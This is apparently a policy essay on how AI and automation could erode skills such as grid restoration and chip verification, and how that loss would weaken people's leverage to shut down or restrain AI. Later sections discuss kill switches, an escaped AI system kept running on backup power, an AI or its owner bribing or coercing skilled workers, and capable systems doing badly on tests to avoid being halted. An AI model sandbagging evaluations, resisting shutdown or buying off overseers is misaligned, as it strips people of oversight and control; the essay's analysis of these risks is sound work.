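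Robots already help with some of the most dangerous work on live lines. Quanta Services, an American contractor, uses a remote-controlled arm that holds live wires out of the way while people replace the pole or insulators. China's State Grid has robots that connect branch wires to live lines under a worker's supervision. On construction sites, a robot from the toolmaker Hilti drills holes in ceilings according to a digital plan. These machines do one known task at a time, and a person sets them up. General-purpose robots might eventually do more, but their hands still wear out too quickly for most of this work.

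Contractors expect AI to change their office work first. In the association's survey, 67 percent thought it would have the greatest impact on estimating and bidding, and 62 percent named scheduling and planning. Contractors know which of their tasks are routine, though they aren't experts on robots.

The shortage could weaken skills. A contractor that can't find qualified electricians may hire beginners who follow an AI's instructions, like the workers with earpieces in Cotra's example. The official figures might then show more electricians, even though fewer of them could work without the AI. Most states limit this by requiring electricians to pass a test before they can work on their own.

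### When the building stops

Data centers are still a small part of construction. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) forecasts that they will reach 4.5 percent of American construction in 2030. Data centers use more electricians than most buildings do, but if companies stopped building them, most electricians would still have homes, factories and offices to wire. Workers who move from one data center project to the next and towns in hubs such as Virginia and Texas would suffer most.

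Line workers are in a safer position because grids also need them for storm repairs, aging equipment and electric cars. Enlit World reports an International Energy Agency estimate that about 8 million people worldwide build, maintain and operate grids, and that this workforce has to grow by at least 1.5 million by 2030.

Apprentices would be the most exposed. Suppose the trade in the example grew by 10 percent a year for five years, to about 16,000 workers, and employers recruited as if the growth would continue. They would have nearly 13,000 apprentices in training. If growth then stopped, the trade would need fewer than 500 new workers a year, and most of the apprentices would have no job to move into. Similarly, American construction lost more than two million jobs between 2006 and 2011 when the housing boom ended, and many of those workers never returned to the industry.

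Employers would probably respond by taking on fewer apprentices. If they took on none for five years, nobody would qualify during the following five. If 3 percent of workers left each year, the trade would shrink by about 14 percent over that second period. By then, the data centers built during the boom would be old enough to need more repairs.

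## Which skills are most exposed

A skill's exposure combines how likely people are to lose it with how much harm the loss would do. Electricians practice their trade every working day, while most grid operators have restarted a dead grid only in drills. People could lose either skill, but the timing and the harm would differ.

### Likely to be lost, or costly to lose

A skill can be likely to disappear but easy to recover. If robots take over swapping failed server trays, technicians will stop doing it, but they could relearn the job quickly. Winding high-voltage transformer coils is less likely to disappear, since manufacturers are currently training more people to do it, but it would be harder to recover because it takes very experienced workers.

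A skill's exposure depends on how likely it is to be lost and how much harm the loss would do. The likelihood depends on how far AI already does the work, how often people still do it without AI, and how many people can do it. The number of people matters because one employer's decision, or a few dozen retirements, can end a small trade. The harm depends on how long training takes, how much of the skill is written down, and how soon people would need it in an emergency.

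| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does AI already do the work? | It gives advice or does paperwork | It does part of the diagnosis or control | It does most of the work on some projects |
| How often do people do it without AI? | Most weeks | Every month or two, or often but increasingly with AI | A few times a year or less |
| How many people can do it? | Hundreds of thousands | Tens of thousands | Thousands |
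| How long does training take, after any degree? | Less than a year | One to two years | More than two years |
| How much have people written down? | Nearly all of it | The routine part | Little |
| How soon would people need it? | After months | Within days or weeks | Within hours |

The next table applies these questions to eight kinds of work. The headcounts are rough estimates for the United States, except for EUV service and fab process engineering, which are mostly done elsewhere.

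| Skill | AI | Practice | People | Likely to be lost | Training | Written | Urgency | Costly to lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid restoration | 1 | 3 | 3 | **7** | 2 | 2 | 3 | **7** | **14** |
| Chip verification | 3 | 2 | 2 | **7** | 3 | 2 | 1 | **6** | **13** |
| Data center operation | 2 | 3 | 1 | **6** | 1 | 2 | 3 | **6** | **12** |
| Reactor operation | 1 | 2 | 3 | **6** | 2 | 1 | 3 | **6** | **12** |
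| Fab process engineering | 2 | 1 | 2 | **5** | 2 | 3 | 2 | **7** | **12** |
| EUV service | 1 | 1 | 3 | **5** | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** | **11** |
| Industrial fault-finding | 2 | 1 | 1 | **4** | 2 | 3 | 2 | **7** | **11** |
| Electrical trades | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | **7** | **10** |

These scores are judgments, and someone else could reasonably change many of them by a point, which would be enough to reorder the middle of the table. Multiplying the two subtotals instead of adding them doesn't change the top or the bottom, with grid restoration at 49, chip verification at 42 and the electrical trades at 21.

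Some scores depend on how broadly one defines the skill. Data center operation here means running and restarting the cooling by hand. It gets only one point for the number of people because the United States had 495,000 heating, air-conditioning and refrigeration mechanics in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. Many of them could learn a site's chillers fairly quickly, though few could reach the site before the servers overheated. The reactor scores are for today's large plants. Operators of a microreactor that cools itself might practice less but would have longer to act, so the total could stay the same.

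### The top and bottom of the table

Grid restoration ranks first even though AI has barely touched it. Its likelihood score reflects that few people do this work and they rarely get to practice it, which was true long before AI agents. Operators get some of the practice they would need for a restart from controlling voltage and frequency every day, so AI could make these problems worse by taking over that work. Because operators still get this everyday practice, three points for practice may be too harsh. With two, grid restoration would tie with chip verification.

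Grid companies could reduce this exposure more easily than most employers on the list because they already have the operators, the simulators and a legal duty to train. If operators practiced restarts every month, the practice score would fall to two or even one without any change to the grid.

Chip verification is exposed for nearly the opposite reasons. Engineers do it all the time, but AI has advanced further here than in any other work in the table, and it can advance further without robots. Engineers mostly use AI to find the causes of failures and to write tests, and they would need both skills to repair a design without it. Lost experience would also be slow to replace. An advanced chip takes 18 to 36 months to bring to market, so a new engineer would need three to six years to work on two of them from start to finish.

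Chip verification scores lowest for urgency because finished designs don't wear out. It would rank lower overall if people were sure they would always have the AI.

The electrical trades come last only because hundreds of thousands of people do the work every week and robots can't yet do most of it. By these scores, losing these skills would do as much harm as losing the ability to restart a grid, because training takes so long. If contractors began hiring beginners who followed an AI's instructions, the scores for AI and practice might each rise by a point, which would bring the total to 12, the same as for reactor operation.

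### Giving one question more weight

Adding up the points treats all six questions as equally important, which is hard to justify. This table shows what happens if one question counts double.

| Question that counts double | Highest totals | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chip verification 16, grid restoration 15 | Grid restoration loses first place |
| Practice | Grid restoration 17, chip verification and data center operation 15 | Data center operation rises to joint second |
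| People | Grid restoration 17, chip verification and reactor operation 15 | EUV service rises to joint fourth |
| Training | Grid restoration and chip verification 16 | The electrical trades share last place with three others |
| Written | Grid restoration 16, chip verification and fab process engineering 15 | Fab process engineering rises to joint second |
| Urgency | Grid restoration 17, data center and reactor operation 15 | Chip verification falls to joint fourth |

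The right weights depend on what someone is preparing for. A city planning for a sudden blackout should give urgency the most weight. A government worried that people will slowly lose the ability to make chips without AI should give more weight to training and written knowledge, because those determine how long a recovery would take.

The AI scores will probably change the fastest. If AI could do most of every job in the table, all eight skills would get three points for that question. Grid restoration would then rank first with 16 points and reactor operation second with 14. Chip verification, which ranks second today partly because AI began doing that work early, would tie for third with three other skills.

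### Who is about to retire

The table describes the people who have these skills now, and their ages give some idea of how long they will stay. The shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 figures for American workers.

| Occupation | Under 35 | 55 and over | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 29% | 31% | 44.6 |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 32% | 23% | 42.9 |
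| Computer hardware engineers | 35% | 27% | 42.7 |
| Power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers | 30% | 23% | Not given |
| Electricians | 41% | 18% | 39.6 |
| Power line workers | 50% | 12% | 36.3 |
| All workers | 34% | 23% | 42.2 |

Engineers and plant operators are about as old as other workers, but nearly a third of mechanics are 55 or over. Much of the mechanics' skill at finding faults is tacit, and employers have perhaps ten years to pass it on before the older ones retire. Given these ages, industrial fault-finding looks more exposed than its 11 points suggest, and the electrical trades look less exposed than their score.

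The American utility workforce isn't dramatically older than the workforce as a whole, though the power industry often describes its position as much worse. T&D World's *Addressing the Utility Workforce Crisis* reports that more than half of utility workers are 45 or older. The share is about 48 percent among plant operators and dispatchers, and 43 percent among all American workers. The article also forecasts that between a third and a half of utility workers will become eligible to retire within five to ten years, but many people keep working after they become eligible.

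*The future of the energy workforce* (IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney, 2025) surveyed more than 700 power engineers around the world and found that only about 15 percent planned to retire in the next decade. In a workforce with 40-year careers and evenly spread ages, 25 percent would retire in that time. Plans can change, and the respondents may not be typical, but the survey doesn't suggest a wave of retirements.

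Growth may be a bigger problem. IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney expect demand for power engineers to grow by 450,000 to 1.5 million worldwide by 2030, which could more than double the workforce. If the workforce doubled in five years, at least half of all power engineers would have less than five years' experience. The upper figure assumes very fast investment in clean energy, which now looks unlikely in the United States. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* reports that American energy employment shrank by about 1 percent in 2025. Only transmission, distribution and storage added jobs, partly because of data centers.

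Experienced engineers could do more of the teaching if more employers offered part-time work. In the survey, 39 percent of engineers wanted to move to part-time work, but only 25 percent of employers offered it. A retired engineer who came in two days a week could run restart drills or explain why an old substation has unusual settings. This teaching is more useful because of turnover, as almost half of power engineers had changed jobs, moved to another employer or left the industry within three years.

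There is much less data on grid operators. The 40,000 plant operators, distributors and dispatchers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table include people who run single power plants and would not direct a restart. Data USA's *Power plant operators, distributors, & dispatchers* puts the same group at 48,500 in the same year, so even the basic count is uncertain by about a fifth. It gives their average age as 42.5. NERC surveys certified operators about their jobs to decide what its exams should cover, but it is hard to find figures on how many there are, how old they are and how many join each year. NERC could use the same survey to ask operators whether they have ever taken part in a real restart. If most of those who had were over 55, companies would know to record what they remember.

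### Fewer computer science students

In fall 2026, US enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent at the graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). These preliminary figures continue an earlier decline. The Computing Research Association found that the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9 percent in 2025 at departments that report to it every year. Those departments still awarded a record number of degrees that year because students take about four years to graduate, so employers will feel most of the decline around 2029 and 2030.

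Many chip engineers study electrical or computer engineering, so the drop in computer science majors matters less for chips than it might seem. Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering*, quoting The Washington Post, reports that the number of engineering majors rose by 7.3 percent in fall 2025 and the number of electrical engineering majors by 14 percent. Undergraduate engineering enrollment was still growing in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). Of the students who started a bachelor's degree in fall 2024, 93.1 percent of those in engineering were still enrolled a year later, compared with 85.0 percent of those in computer science.

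Some students who avoid computer science may go into chips or power instead. Professors interviewed for a study by IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney complained that power engineering was losing students to IT. If students now expect AI to take programming jobs, that competition should ease.

Chip verification is the part of chip design most likely to suffer from a shortage of computer scientists. Verification engineers check designs with testbenches, which are programs, and programmers also write the EDA software that engineers would need if they had to work without AI agents. The size of any effect depends on what share of verification engineers studied computer science, which the enrollment figures don't show.

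Graduate enrollment is a more direct concern for specialized design work. The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) reports that graduate engineering enrollment fell by 2.2 percent in fall 2025. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026), citing a National Science Foundation survey, reports that new full-time enrollment across graduate science, engineering and health programs fell by about 10 percent that year. That total covers far more than engineering, so it can't be used to estimate how many fewer chip designers there will be.

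American employers don't seem to be running out of hardware engineers yet. The number employed rose from 85,000 in 2024 to 94,000 in 2025, and the number of electrical and electronics engineers rose from 266,000 to 284,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, though part of those increases could be sampling error. The bureau has no separate category for verification engineers or fab process engineers, so its figures can't show whether either group is aging or growing. For process engineers, age and recruitment matter most in Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix have most of their experienced staff.

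## What the loss would mean for human leverage over AI

If people lose the most exposed skills, they will have more trouble restoring electricity or fixing a chip. They could also lose leverage over AI, which is the ability to change what AI systems or their owners do by stopping, withholding or replacing something those systems or owners need. How much leverage people lose depends on which skills they lose, because leverage comes from several powers.

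### Four powers

| Power | What people would do | Skills it takes | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI systems | Switch off the chips, or cut their power or cooling | Finding the right machines, isolating them and disabling their backup power | Minutes to days |
| Withhold work that AI needs | Refuse to service, repair or build its infrastructure | Any skill that AI's owners can't get elsewhere, such as EUV service | Weeks to months |
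| Run essential services without AI | Operate the grid, water supply and hospitals by manual fallback | Grid operation and restoration, reactor operation, fault-finding | Hours to weeks |
| Rebuild the infrastructure differently | Replace chips and control systems with ones that people understand | Chip design and verification, fab process engineering, the electrical trades | Years |

People could lose these powers separately. Withholding work gives them no leverage once machines can do the work, even if people are still good at it. People can't run services without AI once they lose the skills, regardless of what machines can do. They might still be able to stop AI after both changes, since that takes less skill, but officials would hesitate if hospitals would lose power as a result.

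The ability to rebuild determines a country's options after a shutdown. If a country could switch off its AI systems and get by for a year, but couldn't design or make different chips, it would eventually have to choose between switching the same systems back on and doing without them for good.

### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. The argument that losing skills means losing influence builds on this claim. If AI could maintain its own infrastructure, its owners would no longer need people to do it. People could also lose influence while AI still depended on their work, if they came to rely on AI so heavily that they would suffer too much by refusing to cooperate.

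Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and striking, from the implicit influence that comes from being needed. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike is less of a threat if the employer can replace the strikers with AI, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to please its citizens.

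Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this argument into a bargaining model. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI cares nothing for people, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only if:

(1 − *θ*) + *γ* > *x*

Here *θ* is the share of its output that the AI could produce without people, so 1 − *θ* is the share it gains from their cooperation. *γ* is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a share of its maximum output. *x* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before. If AI doubles what people can do with each unit of resources, they need half as much, so *x* is 0.5. If the AI could produce 60 percent of its output alone and people could do 20 percent damage, the total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 people need. If it could produce 90 percent alone,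 the total would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and no bargain it would accept could leave people as well off as before.

Meeting this condition makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. In the model, an AI that bargains hard enough offers people barely more than they would have if talks broke down, or just enough to keep them working if that is more. Maintenance skills matter most here. If talks broke down, people who could run their own services without AI might lose 10 percent of their former well-being, so they could reject any offer that left them worse off than that. People who had forgotten how might lose 60 percent, and would have to accept much worse terms.

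Mohseni assumes that AI's independence and bargaining power will grow, so the model isn't evidence that they will. Today's AI systems don't negotiate over resources. But the model still applies if AI remains a tool, because the other side in the bargaining is then whoever controls the AI.

### Coal miners and oil tankers

Coal is the best historical case of workers gaining political influence from infrastructure. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, argues that coal gave workers power that earlier fuels had not. Firewood came from forests across the countryside, but coal came from a few regions and traveled along a few railways and canals, so miners, railway workers and dockers could cut off much of a country's energy by stopping work together.

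Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. In 1890, a strike in England and Wales grew to 260,000 people. Mitchell argues that the threat of strikes helped push factory owners and their political allies to accept welfare programs and universal suffrage.

Skill also mattered. A pair of miners usually worked their own section of the seam with little supervision and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof. Many strikes were attempts to defend this independence, including against machines.

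After the Second World War, American planners helped shift Western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken the coal miners. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so it takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy. Pipelines and pumps replaced many of the railway workers. If a strike closed one oilfield, shipping companies could send their tankers to another. Mitchell told Columbia News that the fluidity of oil "makes it much more difficult for people to build power."

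The miners lost their influence because their customers found another source of energy, not because they forgot how to mine. Withholding skilled work gives workers leverage only while the buyer has no substitute, and training more people in the skill can't restore that leverage once a substitute exists.

Technicians who walked out of one data center would achieve little, because software can send users' questions to another. ASML's engineers would have more leverage if they stopped work, because chipmakers have no other supplier of EUV lithography machines, though existing chips would keep running.

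Coal was only one source of the workers' success, along with their organizations and political allies. Some of their strikes failed. Employers could make concessions that workers could check, such as shorter hours, but an AI system's promise to behave differently might be much harder to verify.

### The price of switching off

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a stage of "irreversible entanglement", when people can't remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. At this stage, livelihoods depend on automated processes, people lose the skills to take back control, and shutting AI off would do more and more damage. The paper compares this to a power grid, which no society can shut off without immense harm.

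Their account also leaves out people's ability to maintain the technology they depend on. People have depended on power grids for a century without losing control of them because, as with tractors, they know how to run and repair them. "Irreversible" may be too strong, since people can relearn skills, though perhaps not in time to be useful.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization may keep both the legal authority to stop an AI system and physical access to it, yet find stopping it increasingly hard because the organization has no workable alternative. They suggest asking whether people could in practice reverse the decision to rely on AI, rather than whether they have the right to.

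Suppose shutting down a country's AI systems costs $1 billion a day until people restore manual operation, and the government believes that one of the systems will do $20 billion of harm unless it shuts them all down. The shutdown would cost less than that harm only if people had the skill to restore manual operation in under 20 days.

| | Manual operation in 3 days | Manual operation in 90 days |
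|---|---|---|
| Cost of the shutdown | $3 billion | $90 billion |
| Harm avoided | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Result if the harm is certain | Saves $17 billion | Loses $70 billion |
| Chance of harm that would justify a shutdown | More than 15 percent | None |

The off switch, the law and the officials are the same in both cases, but a threat to shut down is credible only in the first. In the second, the owner of the dangerous system could ignore the threat because carrying it out would hurt the country more than the system would.

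The last row may matter most, since governments will rarely be certain that an AI system is dangerous. With a three-day recovery, they could act on a warning that had a one-in-five chance of being right. With a slower recovery, they would need stronger evidence, which takes time to get. At the break-even point of 20 days, even certain harm would only just justify acting.

If the economy came to rely on AI twice as much, a shutdown would cost $2 billion a day and the break-even point would fall to ten days. Leverage can therefore shrink even if nobody's skills get worse, because people would have to recover twice as fast to keep the same leverage.

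In a real shutdown, some services would recover sooner than others. If output returned steadily over the 90 days, the cost would be about $45 billion, which is still too high. Manual operation would probably also be less efficient than AI, but if it cost $100 million a day more, a 60-day shutdown with a three-day recovery would cost $8.7 billion, and the threat would remain credible. These figures leave out deaths, which could make officials even more reluctant to act.

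At the other extreme, if an AI system threatened millions of lives, shutting it down would be worth far more than $90 billion. Lost skill therefore weakens human leverage most when the harm is serious but limited. Early action may matter most in these cases, if small problems grow when a government can't afford to act on them.

McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that an emergency shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and says organizations need a plan for it. A plan shortens recovery only if people have practiced it. Sienicki and Sienicki say a fallback also has to be independent of whatever has failed. A utility whose backup controller runs on the same AI model as its main one might have to switch off both.

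### Isn't it easy to cut the power?

Shutting down or destroying a data center takes less skill than maintaining one. A technician who couldn't diagnose a chiller could still turn it off, and an army could bomb a data center without knowing how it worked. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival states deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. So people might keep the power to stop AI long after they had lost most of the skills needed to maintain the infrastructure it runs on.

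But even stopping AI takes some preparation. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American officials couldn't quickly and lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity. They would have to find where it was running, and on-site backup power might keep it going, as it did for data centers that lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the company wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to force a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best, and find that current proposals address who should decide on a shutdown but not how to carry it out.

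Switching off one machine may leave the rest of the process running. Other copies of the system might continue elsewhere, and people or software may already have acted on its output. Someone has to understand how the parts are connected to know which ones to stop.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that emergency shutdown systems are standard in industries such as oil refining and chemicals, which is evidence that such switches can work. But whether an off switch is usable depends mostly on whether people have the skills to cope afterward. A refinery's owner can accept a shutdown because the staff know how to restart the plant and customers can buy fuel elsewhere in the meantime.

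### Whose leverage is it?

A handful of companies and governments may hold most of the leverage. ASML, for example, can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely. In Mohseni's model, leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. Suppose a repair is worth $10 million to a data center's owner and a crew would do it for as little as $1 million. If only one crew can do the repair, it can bargain for much of the difference, but if several equally good crews compete, the price falls toward $1 million, however badly the owner needs the repair.

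In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls such a bottleneck stays as well off as before until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI cares nothing for people. Well before that point, everyone else already needs the AI to care about them. Whether the others benefit from the bottleneck depends on how the group treats them.

Mitchell's *A System of Sabotage* (2023), an excerpt from his book, describes how oil companies adopted the workers' method of interrupting supply. They took control of the bottlenecks and limited the flow of oil to keep prices high. A company that controlled a bottleneck in AI's supply chain could likewise use it to make money rather than to make AI safer.

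Governments haven't settled who should be able to stop AI. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The article's title quotes a common worry in smaller countries that a national off switch can't stop systems built in the United States.

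The ability to run services without AI is much less concentrated than the ability to stop an AI system. Thousands of utilities, hospitals and water companies can each keep their own manual fallback without permission from an AI company or a foreign government. A small country with well-practiced grid operators couldn't stop an American AI system, but it could refuse to use one. That would give it at least some bargaining power over the terms of any AI services it bought.

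### Hired, forced or divided

Even people with rare skills may not use them to restrain AI. An AI system or its owner could pay them well, persuade them or threaten them. When Palestinian workers went on strike in Haifa in 1936, the British brought in navy engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to run the port and refinery. In 1948, Iraqi oil workers shut down a pumping station for two weeks. The company surrounded the site with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the strikers' food. They then set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but police trapped them on the way and sent their leaders to prison.

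Training more people doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a strike is less likely to work when many people have the necessary skill. Suppose AI's infrastructure needs 1,000 engineers of a certain kind. If only 1,100 exist, 101 refusals would leave it short. If 10,000 exist, at least 9,001 would have to refuse.

Training many engineers also makes it easier to run services and rebuild infrastructure without AI. If 1,000 of 10,000 engineers went to work for the AI, the other 9,000 could still operate the grid for everyone else. A government worried about bribery or coercion should therefore rely more on being able to manage without AI than on workers' refusal. Dependence on human workers still gives some protection, because they can report what they see, do the work badly or refuse a particular order, and an owner who needs 10,000 engineers has to keep far more people loyal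 than one who needs ten.

Workers may also fail to act together. In 1873, Friedrich Engels rejected the idea of using a general strike as a political weapon, arguing that workers lacked the money and organization to carry one out, and that if they ever had enough of both, they could overthrow the state without a strike. Three decades later, after a wave of strikes paralyzed Russia, Rosa Luxemburg argued that separate disputes could combine into a single force without a unified political movement. Mitchell thinks the railways and canals that carried coal made this possible by connecting the workers' industries.

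Whether a stoppage needs broad agreement among workers depends on how their jobs fit together. Suppose there are five groups, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of joining. If any one group could keep the system running alone, all five have to join, and the chance of that is 33 percent (0.8⁵). If each group does a different essential job, one is enough, and the chance that at least one joins is over 99.9 percent (1 − 0.2⁵). AI infrastructure has many essential jobs, so a stoppage wouldn't necessarily need mass agreement, but one small group could also halt the system for selfish reasons.

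So far, workers have used their scarcity mainly to win better pay and conditions, as construction unions did at TSMC's Arizona fab. That is a reason to doubt that they would organize to restrain AI, but not that they could, since few have yet had a strong motive to try. The other three powers don't depend on a strike, because a government can order a shutdown, pay utilities to practice manual operation and fund a different kind of chip.

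### If AI is on people's side

People would need less leverage over an AI system that reliably acted in their interests. Too much leverage might even be dangerous, because people could switch off a helpful system by mistake or threaten to shut it down for bad ends. Mohseni largely agrees that alignment, meaning how far the AI cares about people's interests, matters more than leverage in the long run. Once AI doesn't need people and they can't harm it, only alignment can keep them as well off as they were.

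The model also suggests that the required alignment could be very high. Suppose AI can manage entirely without people and its goals can always use more resources. As it becomes more capable, it then gives up more for each unit of resources it leaves to people. If people need half of all resources, the AI has to give their interests at least 44 percent of the weight in its decisions when its capability is 1 in the model's units, 89 percent when it is 10, and nearly 99 percent when it is 100. The percentages depend on the choice of units, so only the trend is meaningful. The trend disappears if AI makes people's own resources productive fast enough, or if the AI's goals are easy to satisfy.

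If bargaining failed, an AI with modest goals might leave people alone. They would then lose nothing, as long as they could still look after themselves. But if they had forgotten how to run the power grid, they would suffer even if the AI left without harming them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if every AI system did what its owner asked, the economy as a whole could serve people less and less. Leverage over AI gives people a way to correct that, and time to find out whether an AI system is aligned. Mohseni recommends using that time to bind AI systems to terms for the future, because any deal made later will reflect the AI's stronger position.

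How people use their leverage over AI systems can affect what they learn about them. If a government announces that it will halt any system above a certain level of capability, capable systems, even well-aligned ones that expect to do good, have a reason to do badly on tests. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

People would need many of the same skills even if every AI system were perfectly aligned, because storms, wars and cyberattacks could still shut AI down. In the shutdown example, recovering in three days instead of 90 saves $87 billion. If the chance of such a shutdown were 2 percent a year, the practice needed to recover in three days would be worth up to $1.7 billion a year, not counting any leverage it gave people over AI.
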